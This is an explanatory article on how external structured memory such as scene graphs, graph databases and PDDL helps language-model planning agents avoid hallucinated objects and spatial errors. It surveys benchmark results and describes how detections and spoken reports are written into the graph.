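# How external structured memory reduces hallucinated objects and spatial errors in language-model planning agents

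## What a planning agent has to know about its surroundings

A planning agent uses a language model to turn an instruction into a sequence of actions, which a robot, a simulator or a program carries out. To plan well, the agent needs the world state, meaning the objects that exist at a given moment and their properties, locations and relations. A language model can write a fluent plan without it, but the plan may name objects that are not there or put real objects in the wrong place. One remedy is to keep the world state outside the model, in a structured store such as a graph database. The agent writes to and queries this store, and checks its plans against it.

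Robots had external structured memory before they had language models. *KNOWROB* (Tenorth and Beetz, 2009) described a knowledge base for a household robot that held facts about a kitchen as subject-property-object triples, and *RoboBrain* (2014) put robot knowledge into one large graph. *3D Scene Graph* (2019) turned the scan of a building into a graph of its rooms and objects, and *SayPlan* (Rana, Haviland and colleagues, 2023) had a language model plan over such a graph.

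### One instruction, from text to actions

An example house has three rooms. The kitchen holds a sink, S1, at (0, 0), and a closed cabinet, C1, at (1.5, 2), with a mug, M2, inside. The lounge holds a table, T1, at (6, 2.5), with another mug, M1, on it. The hallway holds an empty shelf, H1. Coordinates are in metres. The only way from the kitchen to the lounge is through the hallway. The house has no dishwasher. A robot stands in the hallway, and someone tells it to put the mug from the cabinet in the sink.

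*Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) splits the work that follows an instruction into four modules, any of which a language model can fill. One of them, goal interpretation, turns the instruction into a formal condition on the final state. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) writes such conditions as node goals (an object and the state it should reach) and edge goals (two objects and the relation that should join them). The mug instruction gives one edge goal, (M2, inside, S1). To produce it, the model must already have chosen M2 over M1, using only the words "from the cabinet".

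Subgoal decomposition then sets out the stages on the way: C1 is open, the robot holds M2, M2 is inside S1. Action sequencing fills in the steps:

```
go_to(kitchen)
go_to(C1)
open(C1)
pick_up(M2)
go_to(S1)
put_in(M2, S1)
```

The fourth module, transition modelling, covers what each action needs and what it changes. A precondition is a fact that must hold before an action can be carried out. For example, C1 must be open before the agent can pick up M2. Ordinary software then carries out the actions. A path planner turns "go to the kitchen" into a route, and a controller moves the wheels and the arm. In a simulator such as *VirtualHome* (2018), where household instructions become step-by-step programs, a simulated agent runs the program instead.

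A designer can limit the verbs in a plan to a short fixed list. *OntoPlan* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) allows sixteen. The words in brackets, however, must name objects and places in the house. These six actions have seven slots for a name, and the model must fill each with the right object or place. It must also put the actions in the right order, which depends on the cabinet being closed, a fact the instruction leaves out.

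### Hallucinated objects and spatial errors

A hallucinated object is an object named in a plan that does not exist in the environment. If someone asks the robot to put M1 in the dishwasher when there is no dishwasher, a plan that ends with put_in(M1, dishwasher) contains a hallucinated object. Chakraborty and colleagues give a similar example, in which a robot told to put knives in a nonexistent dishwasher might load them into an empty cupboard or push at a wall where it expects a control panel.

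Their formal definition is short. Let O be the set of objects in the scene and F(y) the set of objects that the model's output y mentions. The output contains a hallucinated object if at least one member of F(y) lies outside O. (They count impossible states as hallucinations too.)

In an experiment, O is a list that a perception system or an annotator wrote, and it can differ from what is in the room. If the list leaves out a real kettle, a sensible plan that uses the kettle counts as a hallucination. Differences in naming can have the same effect. In one test, Chakraborty and colleagues rename objects in the scene, such as "washing machine" to "washer", and count an output that goes back to "washing machine" as hallucinated. This is fair for a controller that looks objects up by exact name, since the lookup fails just as it would for an invented refrigerator. But the mistake is milder, because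 the model has picked the right object and given it the wrong label.

When an agent plans around an object that doesn't exist, the instruction is often what introduced it. Nam and colleagues include a request to fetch a skateboard from the living room in a building that has no skateboard. The agent can correctly mention the skateboard to say there isn't one, but it makes an error if it plans to pick it up.

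A spatial error is a wrong location, containment, relation, distance or route for an object or place that does exist. In the example house the kinds look like this:

| Kind of spatial error | In the plan | In the house |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong room | The robot looks for M1 in the kitchen | M1 is in the lounge |
| Wrong container | The robot takes M2 out of the sink S1 | M2 is inside the cabinet C1 |
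| Wrong relation | The robot reaches for M1 under the table T1 | M1 is on T1 |
| Wrong distance | The robot fetches M1 as the mug nearest the sink | M2 is 2.5 m from S1, M1 is 6.5 m away |
| Impossible route | The robot drives from the kitchen straight into the lounge | The way leads through the hallway |

The straight-line distances, calculated from the coordinates, are √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5 for the cabinet and √(6² + 2.5²) = 6.5 for the table. Each mug has the same position as whatever holds it.

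An existence check runs outside the model and tests whether every object named in a plan is a node in the store. Every name in the middle column belongs to a real thing, so this check would let all five plans through. Catching spatial errors requires checking relations and positions as well as names.

Li and colleagues classify forgetting to open C1 as a missing step, which is different from a hallucinated object or a spatial error. The plan has the right mug in the right cabinet, but it fails because it doesn't meet the precondition that the cabinet be open. A task success rate doesn't distinguish between these types of failure, so a system can raise its rate by repairing missing steps while still hallucinating objects such as dishwashers.

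### Four places to keep the world state

A language model works on text, so the facts about the house have to reach it in some form. The first candidate is the model's weights, the numbers set by training. They encode a lot about houses in general, such as that people keep mugs in cabinets and that kitchens often have dishwashers, but nothing about M2. Storing facts about M2 there would be a poor idea anyway, because a mug may move several times a day and each move would require changing the weights. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) notes that changing a single fact in the weights takes retraining, an editing procedure or some other patch, all of which can disturb other abilities.

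The running transcript records the instruction, the robot's actions so far and what it observed after each. It sits in the context window, which is the text a model can read at one time. Keeping this memory takes almost no extra work, and it may be enough for a short errand. But a plan depends on the current state, which the model has to work out from the transcript's list of events. Once the robot has moved M2, the transcript contains both "M2 is in C1" and "M2 is in S1", perhaps forty steps apart, and the model has to determine which is still true. The window also has a maximum length, and the transcript is lost when the session ends unless something saves it.

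A text or JSON summary replaces the history with a description of the present. JSON is a plain-text format for labelled values, and a simplified entry for the cabinet might read {name: C1, type: cabinet, room: kitchen, state: closed, position: [1.5, 2]}. A summary is much easier to plan from than a transcript, but it has to be rewritten after every change, and Zhou and colleagues warn that summaries drift. Summaries also grow with the environment. *Structured Interfaces for Automated Reasoning with 3D Scene Graphs* (Ray, Arkin and colleagues, 2025) uses an outdoor map of 314 objects, 15,944 places and 124 regions, which takes roughly seventeen million tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads) to write out in full. Researchers often compare other methods with a full-context baseline, a system that puts the whole history or the whole graph into the context window instead of querying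 a store.

An external store is software outside the model that keeps the state and returns parts of it on request. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-based Agent Memory*, define four basic operations for it: write adds an entry, read returns the entries that match a query, update changes an entry and delete removes one. When the robot moves M2, a single update replaces "inside C1" with "inside S1", so no contradictory line remains to mislead the model. Zhou and colleagues explain the benefit with a shopping list, an example in the spirit of Donald Norman's work on cognitive aids. The list turns a recall problem into a recognition problem, which is easier, without enlarging the shopper's memory.

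A JSON summary is easy to confuse with an external store because both can hold the same facts in the same structure. The summary is included in every prompt, whereas with a store, only the answers to queries enter the context window. The model can still misread an answer or write a plan without querying the store.

A store can also be wrong. A camera's misdetection can easily create a phantom node, an entry for an object that never existed. The store may also contain a stale entry, one that was true but no longer is. If a guest carries M1 out to the garden while the robot is in the kitchen, "M1 on T1" becomes stale immediately, but the store doesn't change until somebody looks at the table again.

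### The house as a graph

Graphs are a common choice for such a store, since so much of the world state consists of relations. A graph consists of nodes and of edges that join them. In a scene graph the nodes are objects, places and rooms, and the edges are relations such as "on", "inside" and "connected to". Nodes and edges can both carry properties, which are named values such as a position or the state "closed". The example house comes to nine nodes and eight edges:

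```
NODES
kitchen   room
lounge    room
hallway   room
S1        sink      position (0, 0)
C1        cabinet   position (1.5, 2)   state: closed
T1        table     position (6, 2.5)
H1        shelf
M1        mug
M2        mug

EDGES
S1 in kitchen
C1 in kitchen
T1 in lounge
H1 in hallway
M2 inside C1
M1 on T1
kitchen connected to hallway
hallway connected to lounge
```

This list implies facts that it does not state. No edge links M2 to the kitchen, but M2 is inside C1 and C1 is in the kitchen. A planner can also infer that the shelf is empty because no object has an edge to it, and that the dishwasher is absent because it has no node. Designers differ on how many of these implied facts to store. Tenorth and Beetz store the positions of objects and compute relations such as "on" and "in" when a query needs them, since storing every possible relation would be wasteful. Nam and colleagues instead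 use a reasoning program to add the implied facts to the store, which expands 2,908 stated facts to 19,394 in one of their scenes. One of their rules places a carried object wherever the robot is, so a mug in the gripper changes rooms with the robot.

Rotondi, Argenziano and colleagues (2026), in *3D Scene Graphs*, give the general definition as a tuple:

G = (V, V_g, V_f, E, E_f, [L])

V is the set of nodes and E the set of edges. Edges normally have a direction, since "M2 inside C1" and "C1 inside M2" mean different things, and two nodes may share several edges. V_g links each node to the part of a 3D map that it occupies; the coordinates of S1 are a crude version of this. V_f and E_f assign properties to the nodes and edges. L is optional and sorts the nodes into layers. Any of these components may have a time index, so that a graph can record "C1 is a cabinet" as permanent and "C1 is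 closed" as true for now. Nam and colleagues divide their store in the same way. The static part holds rooms and their connections, and the dynamic part holds objects, states and relations, which the agent updates as it works.

Layers usually run from fine detail to coarse. *Hydra* (2022), a system that builds scene graphs in real time while a robot moves, has five: a surface mesh, objects and agents, places (patches of free space the robot can move through), rooms, and the building. The example house needs only objects and rooms. There is no standard set of layers, and the 2019 scene graph also had one for camera positions. Layers reduce the amount of searching, because a query about the kitchen can skip everything stored under the lounge.

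A graph database stores nodes and edges and answers queries, which are requests written in a formal language. One such language is Cypher, used by Neo4j among others, and Ray and colleagues let a language model write Cypher queries against a scene graph. The queries are mostly simple. *Yggdrasil* (Akhavan, Bartoli and colleagues, 2026) lists queries for the nearest object, the objects with a given label, the part of the scene that an observer can see, and the shortest path. In the example house, a query for the mug nearest to S1 returns M2, one for the shortest path from the kitchen to the lounge returns a route through the hallway, and one for objects with the label "dishwasher" returns nothing.

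That empty result makes an existence check possible, but it means only that the database has no dishwasher on record. The house may still have one if the robot has not yet looked everywhere. For an object that nobody has seen, a store can hold a belief, a probability distribution over where the object may be. A kettle might get 80% for the kitchen and 20% for the lounge. Rotondi and colleagues observe that most scene graphs that track change keep a single estimate of the world instead.

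### The same house in PDDL

Classical planners are programs that search for action sequences by rule, without a language model. Many of them read PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, a formal notation for objects, initial state, goals and actions. Its basic unit is the predicate, a true-or-false statement about objects. At the start, for example, (inside M2 C1) is true and (holding M2) is false. Ray and colleagues give (HOLDING BAG1) as the goal for "Pick up the bag", and the mug instruction becomes (inside M2 S1) in the same way. Each action has preconditions and effects. Picking up M2 requires that the robot is at C1, that C1 is open and that the gripper is empty; afterwards (holding M2) is true and (inside M2 C1) is false. The planner searches for a sequence that leads from the initial state to the goal and meets every precondition along the way, so the plan includes opening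 the cabinet even though the instruction doesn't mention it.

This is why several systems have the language model write only the goal and leave the steps to a planner. A scene graph supplies most of the rest of the planning problem, since its nodes become PDDL objects and its edges and properties become predicates. Nam and colleagues define the graph and PDDL vocabularies to match one to one, so that no translation step can introduce errors.

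PDDL rejects names that the problem file doesn't declare. The goal (inside M1 DISHWASHER), for example, fails before any search begins because DISHWASHER isn't declared. PDDL has no similar check for false facts about real objects. If the store wrongly records that the mug M2 is already in the sink, a planner with the goal of putting it there finds the goal satisfied and returns an empty plan. That plan is valid under PDDL's rules, but the mug stays in the cabinet.

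## Why planners invent objects and lose track of real ones

A language model writes a plan one token at a time by picking a likely continuation of the text so far. For the mug errand, that text includes the instruction and, in most systems, some description of the house. Nothing in this procedure limits the names in the plan to things in the description, so a name can also come from the instruction or from associations the model learned in training. The model can lose track of a real object even when the text contains its present location, because the text also contains earlier locations and perhaps hundreds of lines about other things.

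### Measuring invented objects

Chakraborty and colleagues built HEAL to elicit and count invented objects. They gave 12 language models 2,574 prompts, 1,596 from VirtualHome and 978 from BEHAVIOR, a second simulator of household tasks. Each prompt contained an instruction and a structured list of the scene's objects and their states. The model had to turn the instruction into node goals and edge goals, so the experiment covers only goal interpretation.

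The instruction and the scene list can be mismatched in one of four ways. Distractor injection adds up to three absent objects to the instruction without changing the task. For example, a request to find the laundry basket becomes a request to find it past the microwave, in a home with no microwave. Object removal deletes an object the task needs from the list. Synonym substitution renames objects in the list, so that soap becomes detergent. In a scene-task contradiction, the list comes from an unrelated scene. For example, the robot is asked to put soap into a washing machine, but the list contains a table and a plate instead. Distractors and synonyms don't change the correct goal, but when a needed object is missing or the whole scene is unrelated, the correct response is an empty goal or a refusal.

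Two measures, both from research on image captions, count the errors:

```
CHAIR = absent objects that the output mentions
        / all objects that the output mentions

POPE  = absent objects that the output mentions
        / absent objects that the experimenters ask about
```

Suppose someone tells the robot in the example house to put M1 in the dishwasher, and the model returns (M1, inside, dishwasher). One of the two objects is absent from the house, so CHAIR is 50%. If the output also listed six real objects, CHAIR would drop to 1/8, or 12.5%, even though the output would still include the dishwasher. For POPE, the experimenters list objects they know to be absent and check whether the output mentions each one, so the score does not depend on the output's length. Here the list contains only the dishwasher, and POPE is 100% in both cases.

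The table gives CHAIR for objects in VirtualHome, in percent.

| Model | Original prompts | Distractors | Needed object removed | Synonyms | Unrelated scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 22.6 | 36.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 31.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 0.6 | 22.4 | 5.7 | 36.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.5 | 12.8 | 22.8 | 8.0 | 37.6 |
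| Llama 3 8B | 3.7 | 25.6 | 20.4 | 17.0 | 38.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.4 | 27.1 | 31.7 | 16.2 | 52.6 |

Most of these models rarely invent objects on the original prompts. GPT-4o's rate rises from 1.0% on those prompts to 36.8% when the scene is unrelated, and its outputs mention 61% of the missing objects as measured by POPE. Gemini 2.0 Flash has the lowest rate in every column, but its successor does far worse whenever something is missing.

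Hallucination rates in BEHAVIOR were mostly lower, and the two measures sometimes gave conflicting results. With unrelated scenes, Gemma 2 9B's rate was 73.1% by CHAIR but 19.7% by POPE. This can happen if a model usually returns an empty goal, because the few objects it does mention are then nearly all invented.

### Where the invented names come from

Some invented objects come from the instruction itself. Models are trained to follow instructions, and they tend to complete a request as worded, even the parts the scene cannot support. In one HEAL prompt, the task was to put the books into a carton, but the scene had no books. The model still produced goals for book.n.01_1 and book.n.01_2. It had turned the plural into two objects and numbered them in the simulator's format, so the names look as if they came from a lookup.

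The distractor count is harsh in some cases. In one scene without a printer, the robot was instructed not to bump into the printer. An output with the goal of not touching the printer counted as a hallucination, even though pursuing that goal would do no harm.

Associations from training also lead models to invent objects. Text about washing clothes usually mentions a washing machine, so a laundry task makes those words likely even when the scene list doesn't include them. When Chakraborty and colleagues removed both the soap and the washing machine from a scene, models tended to invent the machine but not the soap. The gap between the two simulators fits this explanation too. BEHAVIOR instructions mostly state which object goes where, while a VirtualHome instruction may only ask the robot to write an email, so the model has to supply a computer and a keyboard.

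Step-by-step reasoning doesn't reliably help. Two of the smaller models, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, print their reasoning before they answer. One such trace includes a statement that the list has no washing machine, but the model then adds one on the grounds that the task implies it. In unrelated scenes, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a CHAIR of 36.0% with its reasoning mode on and 18.4% with it off. With renamed objects, however, reasoning lowered the rate from 12.7% to 5.7%.

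When objects are renamed, a model may mix the old and new names in one output. In one scene, the object list had a pail and a basin where the instruction had a bucket and a sink. The model put the detergent in the "pail" and then the "bucket" next to the basin. This kind of variation is good style in ordinary prose. Synonyms caused the fewest errors across all models combined, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet had its highest error rate with them. Larger models have no clear advantage with synonyms. GPT-4o had a higher error rate than Llama 3 8B.

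### A complete list is not enough

The models tested in HEAL invented objects even though every prompt listed all the objects in the scene, so a lack of information was not the cause. Giving a model the world state does not ensure that its plan uses it, whether the state comes from a list in the prompt or from a query to an external store.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested whether models could repair their own output. After the first answer, three models received one of two kinds of feedback. The general kind told the model that its response was inconsistent with the scene and asked for a better one. The specific kind named the invented objects and stated that the scene did not contain them. These are the POPE scores in VirtualHome, in percent:

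| Model and condition | No feedback | General advice | Invented objects named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, distractors | 60.5 | 46.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, distractors | 81.0 | 65.5 | 5.3 |
| Qwen 14B, distractors | 72.7 | 47.7 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, unrelated scene | 66.5 | 59.1 | 25.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, unrelated scene | 66.8 | 60.6 | 34.7 |
| Qwen 14B, unrelated scene | 70.7 | 55.4 | 42.4 |

Feedback that named the missing objects removed almost every distractor. It worked less well in unrelated scenes, where the model had no feasible goal to fall back on. There, between a quarter and two fifths of the missing objects stayed in the output even after the feedback listed them as absent. Software can produce this feedback automatically, because an existence check returns the names of the missing objects.

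A plan can be wrong even when every object in it exists. When instructed to turn on the washing machine in a scene that listed a bathroom and a shower, the model returned the goal of turning on the shower. Because the shower exists, neither measure counts this as an error, and an existence check would accept the goal. In another case, the model correctly output that there was no cat to pick up, then set the goal of picking up a pair of trousers.

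Such substitutions seem to be common. Chakraborty and colleagues tested five larger models on VirtualHome and counted how many of the outputs with no invented object were refusals or empty goals. In scenes unrelated to the task, the share ranged from 17% for Mistral Large to 74% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. When only a needed object was missing, the highest share was 20%. Expecting an empty goal is strict in that second condition, since part of the task may still be possible, but the result does show that these models seldom stop when an object is missing.

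HEAL did not test spatial relations, counts, or attributes such as colour, so its rates don't measure how often a model puts a real mug in the wrong cabinet. *LookPlanGraph* (2025), which describes a planner that works over a scene graph, reports a few errors involving real objects. A model writing PDDL placed a carton inside the floor, although the prompt listed the permitted relations. Another recurring error was an action to discover an object whose location the planner already had.

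### Newer models and impossible requests

HEAL's models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested later models, including GPT-5.4, on 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out, each paired with a photograph from one of five robotics datasets. Some instructions involve an absent object, such as a rubber duck, and some are physically impossible, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup. Others are ambiguous, self-contradictory, or already fulfilled, such as turning off a monitor that is off.

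The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, refrained from acting on 39.0% of the instructions. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which Google built for planning robot actions, did so on 16.5%. When the prompt included warnings or worked examples, the robotics model reached 93.6% and GPT-5.4 Mini 88.6%. Newer models therefore still tend to go along with requests, but this is at least partly a default that a designer can change.

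These percentages are not comparable with HEAL's because they pool eight kinds of bad instruction, and the model has to see from a photograph that the duck is missing, whereas HEAL supplied a list. The correct response to all 6,069 instructions is to hold back, so a robot that refused everything would score 100%. The high scores after prompting therefore don't show how many sensible requests the same prompts would block.

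### Old locations stay in the text

A transcript keeps every earlier location of an object alongside the current one, so the model has to pick out the latest each time it needs the object's location.

In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) isolated this problem by assigning a series of values to one variable and asking models for the current one. Qwen2.5-7B made 333 errors, and in 331 of them it returned an earlier value of the same variable. It almost never confused variables and never made up a value. GPT-4o and models of around 70 billion parameters handled more revisions but still failed when there were 64 old values. When the variable had never changed, they answered every prompt of the same length correctly.

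When the model answers with an old value, it still holds the current one internally but fails to select it. Guo and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to predict the current value. Even when Qwen had answered with an old value, the probe gave the current one an average probability of 85%. Models of this type use an operation called attention to weight earlier parts of the text when they produce the next word. On failures, the share of attention going to old values was 19 percentage points higher than on correct answers.

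A model can return an outdated value even when it gives the current one the most attention, because the old values together can get more. Suppose a mug has been in three other places and is now in the sink. If the sink gets one and a half times as much attention as each earlier location, it gets a third of the total (1.5/4.5) and the old locations get two thirds. Repeating an old value makes this worse. When a conversation mentioned an old value again shortly before the question, Qwen returned old values in 76% to 94% of cases. Labelling the late mention as historical reduced the rate to about 26%.

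There is evidence that language models don't update an internal picture of the world as they read. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used stories about seven boxes in which objects arrive, leave and move, and probed the activations of CodeLlama-13B at the end of each story. Probes for the contents of the box being asked about were right about 90% of the time, against 50% by chance. Probes for the location of each mentioned object, across all the boxes, were right less than 30% of the time, against 12% by chance. The model seems to gather the relevant mentions only once the question shows which box it is about.

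Tang and colleagues found that models handle removal crudely, marking the removed object with a tag that suppresses its name everywhere, not just for the box it left. They studied older open models. Newer systems may work differently inside, but they still lose track of objects. Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 operations that move items among 16 slots, with each move depending on the ones before. Given the whole log and the rules in the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions about the current state correctly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly, with nine of its answers cut off at the output limit. Both models answered all 40 correctly when given a snapshot of the final state instead of the log.

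### Facts lost in long histories

Models can also lose track of the current state as the history they read gets longer. Guo and Guo (2026), in *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, gave models logs of a service gaining and losing permission to write to a database, then asked whether it could write now. Guessing would score 50%. Qwen2.5-14B scored 83% after 8 events and 48% after 256. A stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 95% at 256 events and 87% at 1,024. When it read the current state instead of the log, it scored 99% and used about a twentieth of the tokens.

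The two experiments point to different causes. Guo and colleagues found that old values of the queried variable hurt performance, while unrelated text of the same length did not. Guo and Guo varied updates and filler separately and found nearly the reverse. Raising the number of updates to the queried permission from 3 to 17 made almost no difference, while adding events about other permissions, or lengthening the log, clearly lowered the scores. The type of filler may explain the difference, since updates to other permissions look just like updates to the queried one and are therefore harder to ignore than unrelated text. A household log would contain both kinds of interference, with many moves of M1 and many similar moves of other mugs.

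Guo and Guo also tried having the model keep its own notes. Qwen2.5-14B rewrote a ledger of the current state every 16 events, within a limit of 256 tokens. After 256 events, its answers were no better than chance. The final ledgers averaged 171 tokens, so they had not run out of room, but only 8 of 80 mentioned the permission in question. The model had dropped entries that seemed inactive, and a dropped entry never came back. The same model parsed 35,743 of 35,744 log lines correctly when it saw them one at a time, so reading them was not the difficulty. When ordinary code applied those parsed updates to a stored state, accuracy at 256 events was 80%.

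### Memory in household tasks

*EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests memory in simulated homes with 2,554 episodes. Each episode gives the agent a history of what it saw and did, typically around 80 steps long, and then a task that depends on something in that history. The agent has up to eight actions to finish the task. In the standard setting, the model reads the complete history as text and sees an image of the current view, so this setting is a full-context baseline.

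The tasks fall into four families. In Passive Observation, the agent has to find an object that it saw in passing, such as a laptop on a crowded coffee table. In Dynamic Tracking, it has to fetch an object that has moved, such as a book that went from the bed into a box and then to the desk. Interaction Failure tasks depend on a fact that only a failed action revealed, such as that a drawer is locked. In Experience Generalization, the agent has to apply a household habit. For example, it has to put away a fork after someone has corrected it twice by putting a knife and then a spoon in the drawer.

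| Model | Passive Observation | Dynamic Tracking | Interaction Failure | Experience Generalization | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.0 | 53.9 | 60.5 | 75.4 | 64.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 | 51.6 | 55.1 | 72.9 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 61.0 | 49.5 | 54.4 | 68.0 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.4 | 46.7 | 51.0 | 69.0 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 55.1 | 25.8 | 19.0 | 41.4 | 35.3 |

The figures are success rates in percent. Moved objects were the hardest for every model in the table except GPT-5.4-mini. Liang and colleagues also counted how often an agent repeated a mistake it should have avoided given the history. In 64% of Dynamic Tracking episodes, GPT-5.4-mini went to an outdated or otherwise wrong place before reaching the right one.

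They then examined 400 failed episodes of GPT-5.4-mini, 100 from each family. In 61.3% of these, the failure began when the model acted on a memory that the history contradicted, such as an old location. These memory-use errors dominated Passive Observation, Dynamic Tracking and Experience Generalization. In Interaction Failure, most errors were in reasoning. For example, the agent might avoid the locked drawer but still fail to choose a usable one. Mistakes in carrying out a correct decision, like forgetting to open a container, were uncommon in all four families. The sample covers one fairly small model, so the exact shares may differ for stronger ones.

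An experiment on 800 of the episodes shows how much a perfect lookup could help. GPT-5.4-mini succeeded in 11.0% of them with no history and 36.6% with the full history. Replacing the history with only the fact that decided the task raised success to 69.1% overall, and from 28.5% to 85.5% in Dynamic Tracking. Adding as many past images as would fit instead lowered the overall rate to 26.2% and made the input five times as long.

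The 69.1% is a rough ceiling on what retrieval alone would achieve with this model. Nearly a third of the episodes failed even though the model had the decisive fact, as did more than half of those in Interaction Failure. HEAL's models similarly made errors with a complete scene list in the prompt.

Real memory systems fall short of that ceiling, and some score below the full-context baseline. Liang and colleagues tested five with GPT-5.4-mini, for which the baseline was 35.3%. Three scored lower, at 23.4%, 28.2% and 28.9%, and a fourth, TeleMem, reached 37.8%. Their own system, which keeps current locations in a graph and events and scenes in separate stores, reached 58.9%. A memory system can be very good at one kind of fact and nearly useless for another. TeleMem had the best result on moved objects, 72.0%, but almost the worst on failed actions, 4.2%.

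### How small errors compound

A long plan gives each of these errors many chances to occur. If every step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and one failure ruins the plan, then a plan of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, a ten-step plan succeeds about 60% of the time and a fifty-step plan about 8% of the time. At 99% per step, the fifty-step plan succeeds 61% of the time. For it to succeed 90% of the time, each step would have to succeed 99.8% of the time.

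Real agents don't fit the formula exactly. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on web, operating-system, database and robot tasks that they lengthened one piece at a time. Success fell most on the robot tasks, dropping steeply after even small extensions. On the operating-system and database tasks, it held up for a while and then dropped sharply. A constant error rate would cause the largest losses at the start, so the chance of an error per step probably rises as the task gets longer, which is consistent with the evidence on long histories.

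Only some of these failures are memory problems. Wang and colleagues had a language model sort the failures by type, after checking its labels against a person's on 40 cases. Limited memory, forgotten constraints and false assumptions together accounted for 27.5%. The rest came from planning errors, misread instructions, disturbances in the environment and earlier mistakes that carried forward. An external store could also prevent some of these, such as planning errors that start from a wrong location, but hardly all of them.

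The formula also leaves out recovery. If an agent detects and repairs half of its errors, its effective success rate per step rises from 95% to 97.5%, and the fifty-step plan succeeds 28% of the time. Recent models do recover from errors. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra comes close to a perfect score on several of 12 robot benchmarks. On RoboDojo, a set of tabletop tasks, success roughly tripled when the model could take up to ten times the usual number of steps, because it detected failed actions and tried again. The extra steps helped only modestly on long navigation tasks, where the model could lose its plan and wander.

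Recovery depends on detecting the error, and in many of the remaining failures the model described the scene incorrectly. In one task, a mug's handle overlapped a peg in the camera image. The model treated the overlap as evidence that the mug was hanging there, and the mug ended up on the table. In another, it hung up a pair of headphones, then pulled them off the stand when it went back to adjust an earcup. It also left a refrigerator open while it worked on the next step. The researchers recommend that an agent keep track of the conditions it has achieved and check them again later.

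## Writing to the graph: how the world state is recorded and kept current

Information about the house comes from the robot's sensors, its own actions, and people who mention what they have done. All of it has to be recorded in the external store as changes to nodes and edges. An error written to the graph can do more damage than an error in a single plan, because it stays in the graph and later plans start from it.

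### One write, step by step

Suppose the robot enters the lounge and its camera shows a mug on the table. The first step is to turn the pixels into a labelled position. In *MessyMem* (Banwasi, Muckelroy et al., 2026), a segmentation model outlines every object that belongs to a fixed list of categories, and a depth image places each outline in the room. The output is something like "mug at (6, 2.5)". This doesn't identify which mug it is, so software has to decide whether it is M1 or one that the graph doesn't have yet.

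Without a rule for matching new detections to existing nodes, a robot that looked at mug M1 ten times would record ten mugs. MessyMem merges nearby detections with the same label into one node and creates a new node for any detection that matches none. *EmbodiedLGR* (2026), a memory for robots that explore buildings, likewise updates the existing node when the same object appears again.

Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-DEWM*, describe a stricter procedure for factory robots. Their planner is a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text. The system first discards pairs of detections and stored objects that are too far apart, given the uncertainty in both positions. It scores each remaining pair:

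```
cost = 0.7 × (1 − overlap) + 0.3 × (1 − similarity)
```

Overlap is the volume the two bounding boxes share, divided by the volume they cover together. Similarity is the model's estimate, from 0 to 1, that the two are the same object. An algorithm then searches for the one-to-one matching with the lowest total cost and accepts only pairs with a cost of 0.55 or less. If the new box for M1 overlaps the old one by 0.6 and the similarity is 0.9, the cost is 0.28 + 0.03 = 0.31, and the detection counts as M1.

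When a detection matches an existing node, the system merges it into that node. The new position is an average of the old and detected positions, with a weight that depends on the model's reliability rating for the view. If the stored coordinate is 6.00, the camera gives 6.10 and both are equally precise, a view rated "high" moves the entry to 6.05 and a view rated "low" moves it only to 6.01. A detection without a match is stored as a tentative entry, which becomes a node only after another observation confirms it. This keeps a reflection that looks like a mug for one frame from becoming a phantom node.

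The vision-language model then proposes relations as edges, such as "M1 on T1", and a geometric test accepts or rejects each one. For "on", the centre of the mug must lie above the table's surface, and the vertical gap between the mug and the table must be close to zero.

The last step, removing edges that no longer hold, is the hardest to do from camera images. Suppose someone carries M1 to the shelf H1 while the robot is away, and the robot later sees a mug there. The new box and the old one don't overlap, so the cost is at least 0.7 even if the model is certain that the mugs are identical. With these settings, the system records the mug on the shelf as a third mug, and the graph still has M1 on the table. Each time the robot scans the lounge without seeing M1, the system cuts the old entry's confidence by 5%. The entry counts as uncertain after ten such scans, and the system archives it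 after 45. This slow decay keeps the system from dropping objects that are only temporarily hidden. The system also looks again at any object just before the robot handles it, so the robot shouldn't try to grasp a mug that is gone, but it may still make an unnecessary trip to the lounge.

A person who says "I put the mug from the lounge table on the hallway shelf" tells the agent that the mug on the shelf is the same one that was on the table, which the camera doesn't show.

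### Turning a sentence into an update

Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *L3M+P*, built a memory for household robots that accepts such reports. The world state is a graph whose edges are triplets such as (M1, on, T1) or, for a property, (C1, open, false), and each triplet corresponds to one PDDL predicate. If E(t) is the set of edges at time t, an update removes some edges and adds others:

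```
E(t+1) = E(t) − E_removed + E_added

Report:     "I put the mug from the lounge table on the hallway shelf."
E_removed:  (M1, on, T1)
E_added:    (M1, on, H1)
```

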